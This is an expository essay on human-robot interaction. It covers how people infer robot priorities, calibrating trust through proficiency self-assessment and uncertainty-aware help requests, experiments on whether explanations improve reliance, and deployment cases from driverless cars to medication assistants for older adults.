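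Even in the simple worlds, people who saw only the weights predicted the robot badly, although the weights were its actual priorities. People could also predict the robot well without understanding its weights. After the 2024 study, the researchers asked people to guess the weights, and in the delivery task 28 of the 68 people in the full group got the signs wrong, for instance by treating a penalty as a reward. (Some of them may have understood the penalty but written it as a positive number.) Lee takes this as a further sign that people do not infer reward functions in the way the algorithm assumes.

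Some people may not infer the robot's tradeoffs at all. In the 2021 studies, one participant described memorising patterns and matching moves to them. This can work well in layouts that resemble the examples, but it fails when avoiding a familiar patch of mud requires a much longer detour, because a memorised path doesn't show when the robot will stop avoiding mud. Narayan's participants explained their reasoning more fully, and the 15 who mostly reasoned about costs and tradeoffs generally predicted better than those who copied examples or restated the goal. This result is weak because only 2 participants habitually copied examples, and people who are good at such puzzles may simply be more inclined to think about costs.

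How well someone needs to understand a robot depends on what she has to do. The 2022 paper mentions an engineer certifying a delivery robot and the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter to clear. The owner may only need to predict accurately what the vacuum will do in her own home. The engineer also has to judge whether the robot's tradeoff between speed and safety is acceptable, and she could predict every path correctly without considering this.

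## Matching trust to ability before robots are deployed

Someone who can predict a robot's route still has to decide whether to rely on the robot. The aim should be to match people's trust to the robot's ability rather than simply to increase trust, because trusting a robot that can't do the job does harm. Sonia Chernova, Simmons and three colleagues write in an article for AI Magazine's *NSF's National AI Institutes* (2024) that designers sometimes have to dampen people's trust in a system as well as repair it.

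Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on 90% of trips through empty corridors and 50% of trips through crowds, but a nurse expects it to succeed on 80% of trips everywhere. She trusts it slightly too little in corridors and far too much in crowds. Carrying a parcel herself takes 6 minutes, and she loses 40 minutes when a delivery fails. With her 80% estimate, she expects to lose an average of 8 minutes per trip by using the robot, so she carries every parcel herself.

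Then an optimistic leaflet convinces her that the robot succeeds 90% of the time everywhere. She now expects to spend 4 minutes a trip when she uses it, and she uses it for everything. That saves her an average of 2 minutes on corridor trips, but in crowds the robot's failures mean she spends an average of 20 minutes a trip, 14 more than if she carried the parcel herself. Her expected total for one trip of each kind rises from 12 minutes to 24. It would be 10 if she used the robot only in corridors.

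The nurse needs a separate success rate for each place, because even an accurate average wouldn't help her. If half the trips are in each place, the robot succeeds 70% of the time overall, and if she knows only that figure, she will carry everything herself.

### How a robot can assess itself

A robot could supply those figures through *proficiency self-assessment*, its own estimate of how well it can do, is doing or has done a task. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, a 2022 paper by Norton, Admoni, Simmons and eight others, collects ways to measure this. It defines proficiency by how likely and how fully a robot will accomplish a task, within what time, under what range of conditions and by what standard. A figure such as "90%" is therefore incomplete without details such as "within ten minutes, in empty corridors, with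 the parcel undamaged".

Their measures of the self-assessment itself fall into four groups. The questions in the last column apply them to the delivery robot.

| Group | Measures | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Alignment of uncertainty and performance; risk-averse reward; uncertainty reduction | Does the robot fail more often on trips it was unsure about? |
| Performance | Mission progress; replanning triggers; accuracy versus rejection curves | How much does its success rate rise if it declines the trips it is least sure of? |
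| Time | Predicted versus actual completion time; productive time; reliability; forecasting time | How far off was its estimated arrival time? |
| Events | Interventions; repeated attempts; violations of performance envelopes | How often did someone have to rescue it? |

Norton and colleagues also propose measures for three later stages, in which the robot communicates its estimate, the person interprets it, and the robot perceives the person's response. These stages matter because even a good estimate doesn't help someone who misunderstands it. In their example, a robot warns that it will probably drop a bin of screws, the person asks why, and the robot decides to give more detail. They caution that experiments have not yet robustly validated some of the measures. The framework also leaves out bystanders, so it covers the nurse but not the visitors in the crowd.

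Good self-assessment requires two separate abilities. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich measure *calibration*, how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and *discriminability*, how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Discriminability can be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A delivery robot that succeeds on 70% of its trips and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its discriminability is 0.5, no better than chance. If it instead reports 90% in corridors and 50% in crowds, and those are its actual success rates, it is still perfectly calibrated and its discriminability rises to about 0.74.

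A robot first has to distinguish the places it can handle from those it can't. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that could handle corridors but not laboratory rooms. The robot asked a person about its competence and applied the answers to similar places, such as other corridors, so it didn't have to ask each time.

Some evidence suggests that people make good use of such reports. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a report before the task reduced failures and slightly raised people's trust. In an online navigation study, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, reports helped operators judge when they could rely on the robot. The 2022 paper warns, however, that an estimate made beforehand can quickly become outdated in longer or more complex tasks. For example, the corridor may fill up after the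 robot sets off.

### A robot that asks when it is unsure

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots that learn by copying a human expert. It updates the robot's uncertainty while the robot works, based on the learned policy's recent errors. Because the method treats the policy as a black box, it also works with neural networks.

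In simplified form, the robot predicts the expert's next action, such as where she would move its hand, and puts a margin q on each side of the prediction. Whenever she shows it the right action, the program checks whether that action fell inside the margin and makes an adjustment:

q_new = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here *miss* is 1 if her action fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that step. If α is 0.1, each miss widens the margin nine times as much as each hit narrows it, so the margin settles where about one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by p gives rare feedback more weight, so if an expert steps in on one step in five, each correction counts five times. When the margin gets wide enough, the robot asks for help.

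The method comes with a guarantee that, in the long run, the miss rate approaches α whatever happens in the world. With constant γ and p, the gap after T steps is at most

(B + γ/p) / (γT),

where B is the largest possible error. (This has to be an average over when feedback happens to arrive, since a robot that never heard from the expert could not correct itself.) With invented values of B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the limit is 25/T. After 2,500 steps the miss rate is within 1 percentage point of the target, but after 100 steps it could still be 25 points off. The simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps, and the program reset the margins after every two. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and they base their practical case on experiments.

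The guarantee covers only the average, which creates the same problem as in the nurse example. If a robot spends 80% of its time in corridors and the rest in crowds, it can miss half the time in crowds and still meet a 10% target, as long as it never misses in corridors.

In simulation, the robot had learned to put a cup in one place when the expert began to want it somewhere else. The expert's share of the control rose at once from about 20% of steps to about 60%, compared with about 30% under an older method, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, compared with 1.0 and 0.4 under the older method. The team then tried a real arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. When the operator switched from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot asked for more help than under the older method, and after retraining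 it made clearer zigzags.

These gains came when the expert changed her mind, but when the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the new method did about as well as the older one. This is a significant limit for the delivery robot, whose problems come from its surroundings. The margin widens only after corrections have exposed mistakes, so it would give the robot no warning before its first mistake in a crowd.

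The margin doesn't show why the robot is unsure, either. In *Conformalized Teleoperation*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to robotic arms that people with disabilities steer by joystick. It detected high uncertainty but could not tell whether people in the training data had wanted different things or had moved imprecisely. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues more generally that a single confidence score can hide such differences, and that they call for different responses. A robot should ask when it is unsure what someone wants, but it may need to look again when it is unsure what an action will do.

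Requests for help also take people's time. The 2024 experiments assume the expert always answers, but a busy nurse may not. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the timing of requests as something for the robot to learn.

### Does explanation produce fitting trust?

The argument reconstructed earlier assumes that people rely on robots more wisely when they know the robots' reasons. Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested this online with 160 people in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), and analysed data from 140 of them. Each person went on three missions to search eight buildings in a simulated town. A robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear had to restart the mission.

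Half the robots in the design were always right. The others had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some robots gave only a verdict, some added a confidence level such as 78%, and some added what their sensors had detected. With the always-right robot, explanations made no significant difference to anything. With the faulty robot, they made a large one:

| Faulty robot's explanation | Rated trust (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
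|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 72% | 52% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 92% | 97% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87% | 94% |

People who heard confidence levels rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 and in the perfect one at 6.18, so by this measure they hardly noticed the fault.

Their decisions were much better calibrated than their ratings. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. If that rate held for every group with the faulty robot, the averages imply that people without explanations followed about 78% of its correct verdicts and 57% of its wrong ones, while people given confidence levels followed about 96% and 28%. Those given confidence levels therefore relied on the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what calibrated trust means here. They may have rated the robot highly because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, a faulty robot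 is more useful when it gives some warning of its errors.

This worked because the robot's other sensors sometimes contradicted the camera, which lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong. A robot that was confidently wrong would have misled people. Those who heard only a percentage also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although they could not have known that the camera was at fault.

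In a US Army study, trust ratings depended more on whether a robot made errors than on how much of its reasoning it shared. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) reports an experiment that varied both while people watched a simulated squad of soldiers with a small robot and also looked out for targets. Neither affected target detection, workload or awareness of the situation, but errors reduced trust. The Army Research Laboratory's own account, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), adds that people continued to rate the robot as less reliable after an error even if it made no more, though their ratings slowly recovered.

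The robot in the study always gave some reasons, and the more transparent version added its underlying logic, so the study did not compare giving reasons with giving no reasons. The extra detail increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. It is also hard to say whether people were wrong to keep trusting the robot less after an error, since one error is a good reason to expect others. To judge how much to trust it, they would need to know how often that kind of error happens, and they may not be able to learn this from the logic behind one decision.

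Explanations may matter most in the first few minutes with a new robot. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while watching a toy robot cross three maps, and to press a button if it entered certain squares. They also told half the people that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. The explanation had no overall effect on game performance or rated trust. People who heard it tended to play better on the first two maps, which suggests that they were watching the robot less, but the difference disappeared by the third.

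Watching the robot less is a doubtful benefit when it makes errors on two out of three maps, as this one did. Still, people who got the explanation reported errors as quickly as those who didn't. They also gave higher malfunction ratings after a run with an error than after a run without one. Knowing what a robot is meant to do helps people judge whether it has a fault.

Holly Yanco, a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and a co-author of the proficiency measures, describes a 2013 experiment in which a robot's reliability changed as people worked with it. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, she reports that feedback from the robot left trust unchanged but helped people divide control better between themselves and the robot. The feedback also gave them more work, so she recommends it only when the robot is failing. The groups were small, and the 12 people without feedback averaged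 37 years old while the 16 with it averaged 22, so age may explain some of the difference. But her result agrees with the 2016 study that a trust rating can be a poor guide to whether people use a robot well.

### When transparency backfires

Kerstin Fischer, a linguist who studies how people interact with robots, describes three ways transparency can do harm. It can destroy the illusion that a robot is like a person, which makes interaction less smooth. If a robot reveals an advanced ability, people may assume it has the basic abilities a person would need for it. If it reveals a basic ability, they may draw other unwanted conclusions about what it can do.

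For a delivery robot, losing the illusion that it is a person is probably a gain, since someone who believes it may expect the robot to notice that she is in pain. The objection is stronger for a robot that coaches exercise, because a warm manner may help keep people going. Even then, a designer can keep the friendly voice without having the robot say that it cares, which is the kind of pretence that Arnold and colleagues condemn.

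The two problems about abilities are harder to answer. A robot that explains its route in fluent English encourages people to think that it will understand a shouted "stop". The robot could say that it won't, but it could never list everything it can't do. Designers can ask users what else they think the robot can do, then correct the most dangerous assumptions. Fischer's objections are good reasons to test explanations on people before release, but not to abandon explanations, because people also make assumptions about robots that explain nothing.

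### Is explanation a condition for deployment?

The NSF said in 2018 that autonomous systems "will need" to be transparent. This could mean that without explanation and legibility, robots will be unsafe, people won't accept them, or people and robots will work together badly. Waymo's driverless cars are a good test of the first two. They give hundreds of thousands of rides a week and, according to the company's own safety analyses, are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

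A screen in the car shows riders the route and the road users around them, and a display on the roof can signal that the car is yielding to a pedestrian. These displays help people see what the car has detected and what it will do next, but they do not explain why it chose one route or manoeuvre over another. Evidently, many people will accept a robot without such explanations, and its average safety record can be good without them.

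Riders don't have to supervise a self-driving car, so they can use its track record to decide whether to get in, much as they would with an elevator. A pedestrian at a crossing has a few seconds to work out whether this particular car will stop. She needs legibility much more than a rider does, although the car can provide much of it just by slowing down early.

However, the cars had a weakness that the average did not show. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An explanation to the riders would hardly have prevented this. Better self-assessment might have helped, if it had let the cars recognise in time that they could not handle the closure. A week later they were still running on city streets. The state had in effect done what the nurse should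 do, and relied on the cars only where their record supported it. Engineers still need to know why the cars entered the closure before they can fix the fault, but that explanation can come afterwards and be as technical as they like.

AI-CARING, the institute for older adults where Simmons directs research, works on a much closer relationship, with deployments meant to last months or years. One of its systems, which checks in with people about their medication through conversation, ran for 20 weeks. According to the article in AI Magazine, the system increased acceptance and may have made accidental overdoses less likely.

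How much a user should rely on an assistant changes over the years, even if the assistant doesn't. Suppose an assistant gives two medication reminders a day and gets 1 in 50 wrong, or about 15 a year (these figures are invented). A user who catches nine errors out of ten misses one or two a year. If her memory declines until she catches only three out of ten, she misses about ten a year, and it is no longer safe for her to use the assistant alone, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

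Explaining this to her may not work, because she may forget the explanation or be unable to apply it. Chernova, Simmons and their colleagues write that such an assistant helps overall only if it doesn't need tedious oversight, and that the people who most need it may be the least able to keep track of when it is reliable. Her caregivers and the assistant itself therefore have to take on some of the responsibility, and the assistant should stop doing tasks it can no longer do safely with her.

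Explanation is most clearly needed when a choice depends on values. In his profile on the institute's website, Simmons asks whether an assistant should violate someone's privacy to prevent her from harming herself. Measuring how often the assistant succeeds can't answer that question. She and her family need to know beforehand, while she can still object, when and why the assistant would call the family.
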